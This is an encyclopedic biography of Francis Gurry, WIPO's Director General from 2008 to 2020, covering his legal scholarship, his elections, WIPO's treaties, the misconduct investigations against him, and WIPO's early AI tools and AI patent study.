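# Francis Gurry: Australian intellectual property lawyer and Director General of WIPO, 2008–2020

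## From Melbourne law student to head of WIPO, 1974–2008

Francis Gurry is an Australian lawyer who led the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) from October 2008 to September 2020. WIPO is the United Nations agency in Geneva for patents, trademarks, designs and copyright. Gurry had already worked there for 23 years when he became its head. Before joining, he wrote *Breach of Confidence* (1984), a standard work on how English law protects secrets.

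### What WIPO does and who pays for it

Intellectual property (IP) means legal rights over creations of the mind. A patent lets an inventor stop others from making or selling an invention for a limited time, usually 20 years, and in return the inventor must publish how it works. Copyright covers books, music, films and software. A trademark protects a sign that identifies a seller's goods, and a design right protects the look of a product. In his acceptance speech, printed in WIPO's *Report adopted by the General Assembly* (2008), Gurry told delegates that IP "is not an end in itself". He said that patents, designs and copyright encourage innovation and creativity, while trademarks keep confusion and fraud out of the market.

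Most of these rights apply only in the country that grants them. An Australian patent has no force in Brazil, so an inventor who wants protection in thirty countries has to obtain it in each one. WIPO's main service, provided under the Patent Cooperation Treaty (PCT), makes this easier. The inventor files one international application, a patent office searches for earlier inventions that might defeat it, WIPO publishes the application, and each country then decides whether to grant a patent. WIPO runs similar systems for trademarks and designs.

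Applicants' fees for all this supply most of WIPO's income. The UN's Joint Inspection Unit (2014) described the agency as "financed mostly by self-generated revenues", and Gurry called the PCT its "financial backbone". The arrangement is politically awkward because companies in rich countries pay most of the fees, while governments, most of them from developing countries, hold the votes. In *In-Depth Interview With WIPO Director General Francis Gurry* (October 2008), a reporter for the Geneva news service Intellectual Property Watch asked him whether those who pay should have more say. Gurry answered that they should not necessarily, though he acknowledged that "natural political weightings" occur in any multilateral process. He thought the fee income gave WIPO the money and expertise to act as a development agency too. In World Intellectual Property Review's *An Interview With Francis Gurry*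 (2010), he added a third role, diplomacy between governments with competing interests.

Member states choose the Director General in two steps. The Coordination Committee, an executive body of 83 states, nominates one candidate. The General Assembly, together with the assemblies of the Paris and Berne Unions, then appoints that person for a fixed term of at least six years. The two unions are the groups of states formed by the nineteenth-century treaties from which WIPO grew. WIPO used the same procedure for the latest vacancy, according to *WIPO's Director General for the Next Six Years Nominated* (2026), and by then had 194 members.

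### Training and early practice

Gurry earned a Bachelor of Laws from the University of Melbourne in 1974, qualified as a barrister and solicitor in the state of Victoria in 1975, and earned a Master of Laws in 1976. (The University of Melbourne later gave him an honorary doctorate, noting that as Director General he had been the highest-ranking Australian in the UN system.) He went to Cambridge as a research student in 1976, held a studentship at Gonville and Caius College in 1978–79, and received his PhD in 1980 along with the law faculty's Yorke Prize. He taught law in Melbourne from 1979 to 1984 and was a visiting professor at Dijon in France in 1982–83.

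Sources disagree about his years in legal practice. The fullest account is WIPO's *Curriculum vitae of Dr. Francis Gurry*, which went to the General Assembly in 2008. According to it, he joined Arthur Robinson & Company in Melbourne in 1974 as an articled clerk, or trainee solicitor, stayed as an attorney until 1976, and worked at the firm Freehills in Sydney in 1984. WIPO's *Curriculum Vitae of Mr. Francis Gurry*, from 2006, omits the legal work of 1974–76 and lists him as practising in both cities from 1979 to 1984, while he was also lecturing. A later WIPO CV has a single entry for 1974–76, "Melbourne and Sydney (1984)", which looks like two periods combined. Eyers (2009), in *Facing up to the IP tsunami*, a profile for the *Australian Financial Review*, seems to place both firms in Sydney and dates Gurry's move to WIPO to 1984, a year earlier than WIPO's own records do.

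The 2008 version is the best guide because only it gives a city and date for each firm. It doesn't show whether he did any legal work during his lecturing years before 1984. It is also unclear whether he had given up the Melbourne post when he went to Freehills, since both entries include 1984.

### *Breach of Confidence*

Little in Gurry's early work concerned IP. The articles he published in 1976 and 1977 dealt with takeover offers, double taxation and the use of executive power. Eyers reported that Gurry's Cambridge thesis, on trade secrets and confidential information, drew him to the field. Oxford University Press published *Breach of Confidence* under its Clarendon imprint in 1984.

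Breach of confidence is the English and Australian legal claim against someone who misuses information received in confidence. Judges built it up case by case, and the usual statement of it comes from *Coco v A.N. Clark (Engineers) Ltd*, an English case about a moped engine, reported in 1969. A claimant has to show that the information was confidential, that the defendant received it in circumstances that created a duty of confidence, and that the defendant used or disclosed it without permission. (The judge in *Coco*, Robert Megarry, left open whether the claimant must also have suffered some harm.)

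Suppose a small food company has worked out how to keep a fresh sauce stable without refrigeration. It explains the process to a contract manufacturer to get a quote for making the sauce. The talks fail, and six months later the manufacturer is selling its own sauce made in the same way. The process was confidential because nobody outside the company had known it. The manufacturer received it only to prepare a quote, and any reasonable business would have understood that limit, so it owed a duty of confidence even if nobody signed anything. Making a rival product went beyond that permission, so the company should win. If the company had already published the process in a patent application, it would lose, because the process would no longer be secret. An inventor therefore has to choose between a patent, which gives strong rights for a fixed time but requires disclosure, and a secret, which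 can last indefinitely but gives no protection against a competitor who works it out independently.

The subject was hard to write about in 1984 because the claim had no single legal root. Lawyers have traced it to contract, property, tort (the law of civil wrongs) and equity, the body of English law that grew out of judges' concern with conscience and fair dealing. The choice matters because, for example, a contract normally binds only the people who made it, while equity can also bind a third party who receives a secret knowing that someone has betrayed a confidence. The same claim also has to cover very different kinds of secret, from factory processes to government papers and personal letters.

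Gurry's *Breach of Confidence* (1984) was the first book to arrange this growing case law systematically, according to the publisher's description reproduced by CIPIL, Cambridge's centre for intellectual property law. Practitioners seem to have found it useful. In the blog post *WIPO: Francis Gurry's Appointment as Director-General*, a lawyer who decided domain-name cases for WIPO called it "one of the best books on the subject" and was still consulting it more than twenty years later. In a notice for a reissue, the publisher described constant demand from practitioners and scholars. A WIPO biography and Melbourne Law School's *Professor Francis Gurry* both record a reprint in 1990, although the lawyer believed the book had never been reprinted.

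The publisher's summary of the second edition, by Aplin, Bently and colleagues, describes the original as "a key source for judges". A list of judgments citing the book would be better evidence, but the claim is plausible because the book was the first systematic text in an area made almost entirely of case law.

Tanya Aplin, Lionel Bently, Phillip Johnson and Simon Malynicz wrote that second edition, which was published in 2012 as *Gurry on Breach of Confidence*. English legal publishers reserve such titles for books whose authors' names have become shorthand for the subject. They rewrote the text, which grew from 487 pages to more than 800. Sundara Rajan (2012), in *Gurry on Breach of Confidence: a review*, found it comprehensive and clear, but centred on the United Kingdom, with too little on American law and only hints about the sacred knowledge of Aboriginal communities. In his foreword,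 Gurry wrote, "Technology has made information precarious," an idea he later brought to the debate about data and AI.

### Rising through WIPO, 1985–2008

Gurry joined WIPO in 1985 as a consultant in the bureau that ran its development work in Asia and the Pacific. In 1988 he became head of the Industrial Property Law Section, which dealt with patents, trademarks and designs. From 1990 he worked in the office of the Director General, Arpad Bogsch, an American lawyer who ran WIPO for 24 years, and in 1991 he became Bogsch's special assistant. He moved to the office of a Deputy Director General in 1993 and became WIPO's Legal Counsel in 1997.

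WIPO's records give different dates for his promotion to Assistant Director General. The 2008 CV gives 1999, while the 2006 CV and a WIPO profile of its senior managers (2007) give 1997. He may have joined top management in 1997 and taken the formal title later, but none of the three sources confirms this. All three give 2003 as the year he became Deputy Director General. By then he was in charge of patents and the PCT. He had taken over the PCT in 2002, when, he recalled, it was still basically a paper operation. He also oversaw the work on traditional knowledge, meaning the medical, farming and cultural knowledge that indigenous and local communities hold collectively and that patent and copyright law are poorly suited to protect. In 2007 he led a desk-by-desk review of WIPO's jobs, which found that the staffing needed to change.

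The achievement from these years most closely associated with Gurry is the WIPO Arbitration and Mediation Center, set up in 1994. In arbitration, the parties let a private decision-maker settle their dispute, while in mediation a neutral person helps them reach their own agreement. Both suit IP because a dispute over one technology can otherwise lead to lawsuits in several countries at once. Gurry had already been making this case to specialists. The domain-name panellist met him in 1992 at a seminar on IP disputes run by a London-based arbitrators' institute, and considered the Center one of the seminar's results. Gurry became the Center's first director and remained responsible for it as he was promoted.

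The Center's main business became disputes over internet domain names. In the 1990s anyone could register an unused .com name without proving any right to it, and some people registered the names of well-known companies to sell to those companies or to mislead customers. Trademark owners could sue, but the registrant might live in another country or be impossible to find. In 1998 the US government asked WIPO to study the problem. WIPO held a public consultation, which fell within Gurry's duties as Legal Counsel responsible for electronic commerce, and reported in April 1999. Later that year ICANN, the non-profit body that coordinates the domain-name system, adopted the Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy (UDRP), drawing on WIPO's recommendations.

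The UDRP works through contract. Anyone who registers a name ending in .com, or in most other general-purpose endings, agrees in advance to submit to it. A trademark owner who files a complaint has to prove all of the following:

- the domain name is identical or confusingly similar to a trademark in which the complainant has rights;
- the registrant has no rights or legitimate interests in the name;
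- the registrant registered the name in bad faith and is using it in bad faith.

A person called Ford who runs a family website under that surname may well have a legitimate interest in the domain name, even if it closely resembles the carmaker's mark, but someone who registers a misspelling of a shoe brand to sell counterfeits does not. One or three panellists decide the case from written submissions, usually within weeks, and the basic fee is about US$1,500. They can order the domain name transferred or cancelled but cannot award damages, and either side may still go to court.

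By July 2020 trademark owners had filed more than 48,000 UDRP complaints with the Center, according to *Finishing Touches* (2020), an interview by the International Trademark Association (INTA). The Center had handled about 700 disputes through its ordinary mediation, arbitration and expert work. It was designed for complex commercial disputes but became, in practice, mostly a fast tribunal for domain names. INTA credited Gurry with establishing the Center. He listed both the Center and the UDRP among the things that pleased him most, but said he "wouldn't claim exclusive credit". The panellist thought the UDRP "arguably the most successful intellectual property ADR scheme of all time" (ADR, or alternative dispute resolution, means settling disputes outside court). The panellist was part of the system, but the number of complaints lends the claim some support.

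### The 2008 election

The post of Director General fell vacant a year early because of a dispute over a date of birth. Kamil Idris of Sudan had joined WIPO in 1982 and had been Director General since 1997. In 2006 he asked WIPO to change his recorded birth year from 1945 to 1954, saying the earlier date was a typing error. Internal auditors then found at least twelve official documents that he had signed with the 1945 date, according to *Investigation Finds WIPO Head Repeatedly Misreported His Age* (New, 2007), which drew on a copy of their confidential findings. The date mattered because his first post at WIPO required ten years of professional experience. If he was born in 1954, he was 28 when he applied and 13 to 16 when he held some of the jobs on his application form. Idris told the investigators that he had kept the old date for consistency and that the previous Director General had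 considered the matter unimportant. He also suggested that the questions were part of an effort to discredit him.

The argument soon divided WIPO's members. The United States pressed for a debate on the audit, and the European Union sought a meeting to suggest that Idris resign, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Pressures High on Eve of WIPO General Assembly* (2007). The African Group supported him. An American diplomatic cable published in Scoop's *Cablegate* recounts that the United States and its allies blocked WIPO's budget when African states rejected a proposed procedure for handling the allegations. Idris eventually agreed to leave on 1 October 2008 instead of in 2009. *WIPO Members Agree on Budget as DG Election Picks Up* (New, 2008) reported that members passed the delayed budget only on 31 March 2008, together with a five per cent cut in patent application fees.

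Fifteen people stood for Director General, among them Gurry's fellow Deputy Director General, Philippe Petit of France. The Coordination Committee voted by secret ballot on 13 May. New (2008) explained in *WIPO Election* that the rules eliminated the two weakest candidates after each round until nine remained, then one at a time. But seven candidates withdrew after the second round, which made the contest much faster and left Gurry, José Graça Aranha of Brazil, who also worked at WIPO, and Masood Khan of Pakistan.

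| Candidate | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Francis Gurry (Australia) | 24 | 26 | 35 | 42 |
| José Graça Aranha (Brazil) | 16 | 18 | 29 | 41 |
| Masood Khan (Pakistan) | 13 | 13 | 19 | – |
| All others | 30 | 26 | – | – |

Gurry led throughout, but his lead narrowed at the end. Once Khan was out, Graça Aranha gained twelve votes and Gurry gained seven. If one of Gurry's voters had chosen the Brazilian instead, the result would have been reversed. Gurry told the members afterwards that he hoped not to face many more contests like it.

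New (2008), in *Francis Gurry Of Australia Wins Nomination To Be Next WIPO Director General*, heard that every region was divided except Latin America and the Caribbean, which backed Graça Aranha, though there was also talk of a general North–South split. Gurry could not have reached 42 votes without some developing countries. The United States, which had led the campaign against Idris, wanted WIPO's management repaired, and its ambassador said that the "much-needed healing" could begin. Brazil's chief cause at WIPO was the Development Agenda, which it had launched with Argentina. Members had adopted the agenda's 45 recommendations the previous autumn. It was meant to make WIPO weigh the interests of developing countries in everything it did, from treaty-making to technical help. Brazil's ambassador responded to the defeat by noting the closeness of the vote and the need to "build respect".

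Gurry had campaigned on both themes. In April he told member states that WIPO's roles as a service provider and a development agency complemented each other. He offered practical projects, such as subsidised access to scientific journals for poorer countries, and wanted international IP rules to accommodate traditional knowledge. He also wanted a better way to handle the world's growing number of patent applications, which mattered most to the companies paying the fees. Raja and Shashikant (2008) described these plans fairly in *United Nations*, a report for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, but they reserved judgment on how much of the Development Agenda he would carry out.

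Because Gurry had won by only one vote, further conflict was possible before the General Assembly met in September. Some people had feared a "witch hunt" against those who had opposed him, and there was a small chance that a member might force a vote on the appointment, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Naming DG Tops List of Policy Administrative Issues for WIPO Assembly* (2008). Gurry spent the summer trying to reconcile the two sides. All the regional groups eventually asked for an appointment by acclamation, the usual practice in UN agencies, and the Assembly appointed him unanimously on 22 September.

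In his speech, he described a system under strain. Inventors filed about 80,000 patent applications worldwide in 1883, when states concluded the Paris Convention, and 1.7 million in 2007. About 3.5 million applications were waiting to be examined. He said copyright still relied on selling physical copies, although the internet could distribute songs and films without them. He thanked the delegates for advice that they would recognise in his plans, and joked that he hoped they would not consider this a violation of their copyright. He took office on 1 October.

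## Twelve years as Director General: results, re-election and misconduct allegations

Gurry took over an agency whose members had held up its budget and pressed his predecessor to leave early. Under the Strategic Realignment Program, which ran from 2008 to 2012, he and his senior managers revised the staff rules, linked spending to planned results and paid more attention to risk.

### Money, management and development

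WIPO's revenue rose by 50 per cent over Gurry's twelve years, according to INTA. When he opened his last assemblies in September 2020, WIPO reported net assets of about CHF 364 million, no debt and no increase in the fees for its international filing systems. There had been more than 400 accessions to its treaties during his tenure, most by developing countries. WIPO had also built an administrative building for 500 people and a conference hall, on time and on budget by Gurry's account, and had moved all its services for outside users online.

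Nearly all these numbers come from WIPO or from Gurry. The Australian Academy of Law's *Francis Gurry*, a member profile, repeats several of them without giving a separate source. The accounts are probably sound, since the auditors gave WIPO an unqualified report for 2019. It is less clear how much of the growth was due to Gurry, because WIPO's fee income rose with filings, which were increasing worldwide, above all in Asia. By 2019 Asia supplied more than half of all applications under the PCT. The surpluses are better evidence of good management than the revenue, because a Director General has more influence over spending than over demand for patents.

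The best independent assessment covers only his first term. In *Review of Management and Administration in the World Intellectual Property Organization*, Tarasov and Flores Callejas (2014), inspectors from the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, reported broad agreement that the reform program had improved WIPO's performance and working culture. They also called relations between management and staff representatives unsatisfactory. They thought member states lacked the means to guide and monitor the secretariat properly, and held the states mainly responsible.

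The opening of WIPO offices abroad caused one of the worst disputes of that term. James Pooley, an American lawyer who ran the patent system under Gurry as a Deputy Director General, said that he and other senior managers learned from newspapers in 2013 that Gurry had been negotiating to open offices in China and Russia. According to Pooley, the controversy made that year's meeting of member states break down. Gurry later told INTA that he could "take some responsibility" for the continuing dispute over the offices, though he thought they did useful work at very low cost. He also admitted in the interview that he tended to do things on his own and had learned that collaboration gave better results.

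Gurry's record on development is harder to judge. In 2020 he told members that WIPO had turned the Development Agenda's recommendations into practical work in many areas, but the UN inspectors' review can't confirm this because they did not examine the substance of WIPO's work on IP. Developing countries disagreed about him. WIPO's *Report* (2016) on a committee meeting about the misconduct allegations records that Tanzania praised his efforts to close development gaps, while Algeria asked for greater equity and more inclusion of member states in WIPO's activities.

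The clearest shortfall was in traditional knowledge. Many developing countries wanted a treaty on it, but members had not agreed on one when Gurry left. They adopted a treaty on genetic resources and associated traditional knowledge in 2024. Gurry blamed major powers that did not want to make new rules through WIPO. That defence is partly fair, since a Director General can't conclude a treaty for governments.

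### The Beijing, Marrakesh and Lisbon agreements

WIPO members concluded three agreements under Gurry. The Beijing Treaty on Audiovisual Performances (2012) gives actors and other performers rights over their work in films, television programmes and videos. Economic rights give them a say over copying and online distribution. Moral rights let them insist on being named and object to distortions that damage their reputation. A 1996 treaty had given musicians similar rights in sound recordings. The Beijing Treaty sets minimum standards for national laws. It took effect only in April 2020, after the thirtieth party joined.

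The Marrakesh Treaty (2013) limits copyright to help people who are blind or otherwise unable to read ordinary print. Turning a book into braille or audio means copying it, which normally requires the copyright owner's permission. Many countries let charities do this without permission, but the exception did not cover sending copies abroad. A Spanish library for the blind might own an audio version of a novel and have no clear right to send it to Argentina, so a library there would have to record the book again. Countries that join the treaty must allow approved organisations to make such copies and exchange them with other member countries.

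By September 2020 the Marrakesh treaty covered 99 countries, according to WIPO. The Accessible Books Consortium, a partnership WIPO launched in 2014 to implement the treaty, listed 640,000 titles, and libraries could exchange 585,000 of them across borders without further clearance. Gurry named the treaty among the achievements that pleased him most. It has the most visible practical results of the three agreements, although the number of titles doesn't show how many people read them.

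The Geneva Act of the Lisbon Agreement (2015) protects product names tied to places. The original agreement, from 1958, covered only appellations of origin, names for products whose qualities come exclusively or essentially from the local environment, including its soil, climate and methods of production. The Geneva Act added geographical indications, a broader category that also covers names of products whose reputation is essentially due to their origin. Producers can seek protection in all participating territories through one registration at WIPO. The Act also allows bodies such as the European Union to join.

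The older agreement had attracted only 28 countries. In WIPO's *Making International IP Law* (2014), Gurry explained that the stronger the protection a treaty offers, the fewer countries usually accept it. The Geneva Act did not fully solve this problem. The United States, which relies mainly on trademark law for such names, opposed it and stayed out.

### The 2014 re-election

Gurry won his second term far more comfortably than his first. According to WIPO, he received 46 of the Coordination Committee's 83 votes in the first round on 6 March 2014. Geoffrey Onyeama of Nigeria received 20, Alfredo Suescum Alfaro of Panama 10 and Jüri Seilenthal of Estonia 7. Seilenthal was eliminated under the rules, Onyeama and Suescum Alfaro withdrew, and the committee nominated Gurry by consensus. The General Assembly appointed him on 8 May.

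Twelve members of Congress had tried to prevent this in November 2013 by asking Secretary of State John Kerry to support another candidate, according to testimony in the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Establishing Accountability at the World Intellectual Property Organization* (2016). Pooley told the committee that Australia wanted Gurry re-elected and that the US government agreed to stand aside, though he acknowledged that he had not been privy to the inside conversations. In April 2014, between the nomination and the appointment, Pooley filed a formal complaint accusing Gurry of involvement in the theft of staff members' DNA and of interfering in an IT contract.

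A year later the UN Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) took up both accusations. In March 2016 it delivered its report to Gabriel Duque, the Colombian ambassador who chaired the General Assembly. *Member States Seek Details Of UN Investigation On Alleged Misconduct At WIPO* (New, 2016) described a three-page summary that Duque had apparently written. Fox News' *Autocratic UN agency head broke rules with sensitive cybersecurity contract award*, an article hostile to Gurry, drew on a heavily redacted 51-page version of the OIOS report. Most of what outsiders know about the findings comes from these two accounts.

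### The DNA samples

In 2007 Gurry, then a Deputy Director General, received anonymous threatening letters. Late that year someone took personal items from three WIPO employees without their consent and gave them to the Swiss police for DNA testing, which proved inconclusive. Gurry's critics accused him of arranging this to identify the writer, and later of trying to cover it up. Miranda Brown, a former Australian diplomat, had supported his 2008 campaign and then became his strategic adviser. She said that she asked for an independent investigation before leaving WIPO in 2012 and that WIPO refused.

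OIOS found no evidence that Gurry took part in collecting the samples or tried to suppress an investigation, according to the summary. It did find strong indications that he had a direct interest in the results. The investigation had a serious gap because the Swiss authorities, who may well have known who supplied the items, refused to cooperate, as Fox News reported.

WIPO later paid one of the employees a six-figure sum and promised not to transfer her out of Geneva without her consent. In return, she withdrew a criminal complaint and several internal ones. Gurry disputed that the settlement's main purpose was to keep attention away from the DNA case, and OIOS found no evidence that the settlement broke WIPO's rules.

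Gurry denied any involvement and said he had no authority over WIPO's security staff. In *WIPO's Gurry hits out at 'fake news'*, a 2020 interview with Managing IP, he complained that the media had barely covered the conclusion, which he quoted as "absolutely no evidence". Managing IP also reported that OIOS had found no evidence against him on this point. But New (2016), in *Gurry Off The Hook, Investigation Ends, WIPO Says*, called the finding inconclusive because investigators had not ruled out his involvement. The two descriptions are compatible. Nobody has produced evidence that Gurry ordered the collection, and whoever did has not been publicly identified.

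### The IT contract

Pooley had alleged that Gurry steered a contract to an Australian company run by a friend. OIOS concluded that Gurry had directly influenced the process to help that company win. Its technical score was less than one per cent higher than its nearest rival's, but its price was almost double, which would normally have disqualified it. Gurry recommended that the evaluators judge the bids on technical quality alone, contrary to WIPO's procurement instructions.

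This mattered because ignoring price can change who wins a tender. In a hypothetical tender with 70 points for quality and 30 for price, one bidder earns 63 points for quality and another earns 62.5. The first charges twice as much, so it gets 15 points for price while the second gets 30. The second bidder wins by 92.5 to 78, but if the evaluators leave out price, the first wins by half a point.

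New's April article put the winner slightly ahead on technical quality, while his October article put it slightly behind in the scoring process, perhaps because he was then counting price as well. He put the extra cost to WIPO at $30,000, but according to Fox News, WIPO later bargained the price down to the original limit.

Gurry told the investigators that he firmly believed the contractor was the best choice, and stressed how much sensitive information WIPO's systems held. OIOS found no evidence that he gained from the award. It recorded that he had known the head of the company since 2002, but a lawyer on the contractor's side denied any friendship in a letter and described only infrequent professional dealings.

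Even if his belief was sincere and correct, it doesn't answer the finding. Tender rules fix the criteria in advance so that a powerful official can't change them to suit a preferred bidder. Germany's delegation told the Coordination Committee in September 2016 that officials could set aside any rule if acting in the organisation's best interests were an excuse. OIOS concluded only that Gurry's conduct "may be inconsistent" with the standards expected of WIPO staff, and recommended that the chair of the General Assembly consider appropriate action against him.

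### Equipment for Iran and North Korea

In March 2012 Brown learned that the US sanctions office had blocked a payment for computer equipment that WIPO was supplying to North Korea. According to Pooley, the shipment included a $7,845 server, a printer costing almost $14,000, a large disk array and a firewall. WIPO had a similar project with Iran. Critics accused Gurry of breaking US law and UN sanctions by sending equipment with possible military uses. Brown also testified, second-hand from WIPO staff, that North Korea had asked for the project in return for supporting Gurry's election.

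WIPO had been sending such equipment to North Korea since at least 2000, eight years before Gurry became Director General. Citing an external review, a congressman told the hearing that WIPO had no procedure for checking shipments against sanctions until 2012. Gurry continued the practice after Brown and Pooley objected.

Brown said Gurry replied that North Korea was a member state like any other and deserved technical cooperation. She said he also maintained that neither US law nor Security Council sanctions bound WIPO. Matthew Parish, the lawyer for WIPO's Staff Council, the employees' union, told Congress that this legal argument was absurd for a UN agency. Australia's ambassador in Washington defended Gurry and described the shipment as standard office equipment.

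The UN Sanctions Committee found that Gurry had not violated UN resolutions in either country, according to Managing IP. Even Pooley told Congress that UN lawyers had concluded the sanctions would not necessarily cover this kind of equipment. Fox News also reported that investigators found no express ban but called Gurry's actions "unjustified".

### The treatment of whistleblowers

Brown reported the North Korean shipment to the American mission in Geneva. She testified that Gurry then accused her of disloyalty and planned to spare her an investigation if she named colleagues who had seen the documents. She said he later told her that he would not renew her contract. She resigned in November 2012.

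Pooley said that WIPO's chief legal officer threatened him after his complaint. WIPO also pressured Gene Quinn, an American patent blogger who had published the complaint. Quinn took it down, as Techdirt's *Remember That Report About WIPO Misconduct That WIPO Tried To Censor* (2014) recounted, but another news site soon reposted it. WIPO later dismissed Moncef Kateb, the president of the Staff Council and a persistent critic of Gurry, on what Parish called an absurd technicality.

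These accusations are serious, but they come from people in conflict with Gurry or from their lawyer, and the reported OIOS findings do not settle whether he retaliated against them. The congressional hearing could not settle this either. IPWatchdog (2016) reported that the committee heard three critics and that Gurry did not respond to its invitation.

The evidence that WIPO protected whistleblowers poorly is stronger. Its ethics office reported to the Director General, so employees who complained about him had to rely on someone who worked for him. Pooley said the office took six months over his complaint and then decided it could do nothing because he had left. The US State Department withheld 15 per cent of its contribution in 2015 and again in 2016 because WIPO had not followed best practice on protecting whistleblowers. Fox News called this the first such penalty for any UN agency.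 It had little effect on WIPO because most of the agency's income comes from fees.

Gurry first commented publicly on the accusations in September 2016, when he told member states that any suggestion that he or his staff had resisted the investigation was "completely unfounded", and complained that leaks had harmed him too. In 2020 he argued that people who make accusations, and the media that report them, should face more scrutiny. He did not address what Brown, Pooley and Kateb said had happened to them in either reply.

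### How the cases ended

Duque and François Xavier Ngarambé of Rwanda, who chaired the Coordination Committee, decided on 5 August 2016 to close the DNA and contract cases without further action. Member states had seen the OIOS report only under supervision, after signing confidentiality agreements and handing over their phones. In a *Joint Statement* (2016), thirteen countries, including the United States, Germany, Nigeria and Pakistan, demanded a copy redacted only to protect witnesses.

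The dispute was about a clause in WIPO's oversight charter, under which reports about the Director General go to the two chairs "for any action deemed appropriate". Gurry argued that members had given the chairs this decision and could not take it back without violating the rule of law. The United States replied that the clause did not give the chairs the sole power to act. Germany added that the chairs had no power to close a case contrary to the investigators' findings. WIPO's Legal Counsel, who worked under Gurry, read the clause as leaving the decision to the chairs and not providing for review by members.

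Many governments wanted the matter to end. Japan saw nothing very problematic in the report, and Singapore supported the chairs after reading it twice. New (2016) reported in *Gurry Speaks On Allegations For First Time As WIPO Members Discuss Actions* that the committee eventually asked for a redacted copy for all members and a review of whistleblower protection.

On 7 October the committee ended its discussions. WIPO announced in a headline that members had "unanimously" closed the cases, but according to the accompanying text, the chairs had closed them and the members had unanimously agreed to keep improving WIPO's procedures. The U.S. government's *U.S. Statement at the WIPO General Assembly* (2016) welcomed changes to the oversight charter but criticised the chairs for closing the investigation before most members had adequate access to the report. The decision ruled out discipline but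 did not overturn the finding on the contract. Neither WIPO nor the UN has published the unredacted report, and the Swiss authorities have never said publicly who gave them the DNA samples.

Gurry left office on 30 September 2020, days after member states gave him a standing ovation. Daren Tang of Singapore succeeded him. Japan awarded Gurry the Grand Cordon of the Order of the Rising Sun in 2021, and Australia made him an Officer of the Order of Australia in 2023.

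## How AI became part of Gurry's work, at WIPO and after

Gurry came to AI through an administrative problem. Offices usually have to compare an application with what already exists before they grant a patent or register a trademark, and applications were increasing faster than offices could check them. In a January 2019 interview with WIPO, he gave the worldwide figures for 2016: about 3.1 million patent applications, 7 million trademark applications and 963,000 design applications. He said no human could sift through so many trademarks and designs. He also expected AI to improve quality and cut costs, but his first reason was volume. Patent applications have since risen further, to a record 3.9 million in 2025, 6 per cent more than the year before (WIPO, 2026).

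### Tools for patent and trademark offices

WIPO Translate, the most widely shared of the tools WIPO built under Gurry, is a neural machine translation system. Such systems learn from large numbers of texts that exist in two languages, and patents are good material because inventors often file the same one in several countries. Examiners need translations because an earlier publication in any country or language can defeat a patent. By the time of the interview, WIPO was sharing the system with 14 intergovernmental organisations and various patent offices.

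WIPO built its trademark tool, which compares pictures, into the Global Brand Database, its online trademark collection. Suppose a brewery applies to register a drawing of a running fox. Examiners traditionally looked for earlier marks using codes for what a picture shows, so a search for foxes could bring up a long list of logos in no useful order. Image-search software typically turns each logo into numbers describing its visual features, then ranks the older marks by how close their numbers are to those of the new one. The examiner still has to decide whether customers would confuse the new mark with an older one. Gurry called the tool a world first and said it was highly accurate and could deliver results in a second. He gave no error rate, which matters because a missed logo can lead to a dispute years later.

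In May 2018, WIPO and an AI specialist at the University of Geneva launched IPCCAT-neural, software that sorts patents. Every patent application receives symbols from the International Patent Classification, a scheme with tens of thousands of categories. Examiners use the symbols to search for earlier inventions. The software learns from documents that people have already classified and suggests symbols for new ones. WIPO planned to retrain it every year.

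Gurry proposed that member states and other institutions supply the data needed to train all these systems, and that WIPO give them the resulting tools in return. The arrangement made sense because collecting and cleaning data is expensive, and few offices could compete with private companies for AI specialists. It offered less to small offices, which had less data to contribute and, as Gurry acknowledged, less need for automation because their staff could still handle the applications. He thought the general policy of open access to registration data would help small offices.

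### Counting AI patents

On 31 January 2019 WIPO published a study of AI, the first in its Technology Trends series. In the preface, Gurry wrote that he hoped to move the debate "away from speculative interpretation" and towards evidence (WIPO, 2019).

The researchers defined AI mainly as learning systems, meaning machines that get better at a task people usually do, with little or no human help. They then searched patent records for key phrases and classification symbols. WIPO's *PATENTSCOPE Artificial Intelligence Index* lets anyone run an equivalent search. The researchers grouped the results by technique, function and industry, so one patent could appear several times. For example, a system that learns to spot pedestrians for a self-driving car would count under machine learning, computer vision and transportation.

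In *Rise of the robots*, Sandys (2019) reported that the researchers extracted the data in March 2018. The last full year of data was 2016, because patent applications normally stay confidential for 18 months.

The study found nearly 340,000 AI-related inventions since the 1950s, more than half of them published since 2013. Gurry told reporters that applicants had *filed* half of them since then, but an application published in January 2013 would typically have been filed in mid-2011. According to WIPO, applications involving deep learning, a technique that uses many-layered neural networks, rose from 118 in 2013 to 2,399 in 2016, while applications in all fields of technology grew by a third. A twentyfold increase in three years can hardly be explained by applicants adopting fashionable terms, though some may have done so.

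The figures are a less reliable guide to which country was ahead. IBM had the largest portfolio, with 8,290 inventions, and Microsoft came second with 5,930. Chinese institutions made up 17 of the top 20 academic applicants. But applicants later sought protection abroad for only 4 per cent of the applications they first filed in China, compared with 32 per cent for the United States and 40 per cent for Japan. Foreign protection is expensive, so applicants tend to seek it for the inventions they value most. Much AI research also never leads to a patent. Gurry accepted that patents were "not perfect indicators" (Saez, 2019, *WIPO Sheds Light On Artificial Intelligence Patenting Trends In New Report*).

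Gurry also thought the numbers settled the debate over whether an IP system dating from the industrial revolution still suited the digital economy. He said patents were not going out of fashion. The study does show that companies still found patents worth the cost, but it can't show that companies would have done less AI research without them.

WIPO later built on the study in a report on patents for generative AI, which produces text, images or other material. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a newer counting method in *Identifying emerging AI technologies using patent data* (2025). This method also combines keywords with classification symbols, but it is designed to be easy to update as new kinds of AI appear.

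### The WIPO Conversation

Gurry had already set out his idea for a policy process in WIPO Magazine's *Francis Gurry on the future of intellectual property* (2017), where he called for a space for "risk-free joint reflection" in which countries could discuss new technologies without committing themselves. He wanted companies to take part because they made the technologies. International organisations often heard only from governments and usually dealt with one subject each, such as health or trade, but AI raised questions about IP, ethics, privacy and security at once.

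WIPO took a narrower first step in May 2018, when it brought IP offices together to discuss how they could use AI in their own work. At the launch of the patent study in January 2019, Gurry said he hoped to start a wider conversation among member states that year, and dismissed the "alarming false notion that we are going to lay out rules". In June he spoke in London at a conference that WIPO held with the UK's IP office. WIPO reported him as saying that the policy questions about data and AI would all eventually need international answers, but that the world's capacity to agree on anything was "extremely limited".

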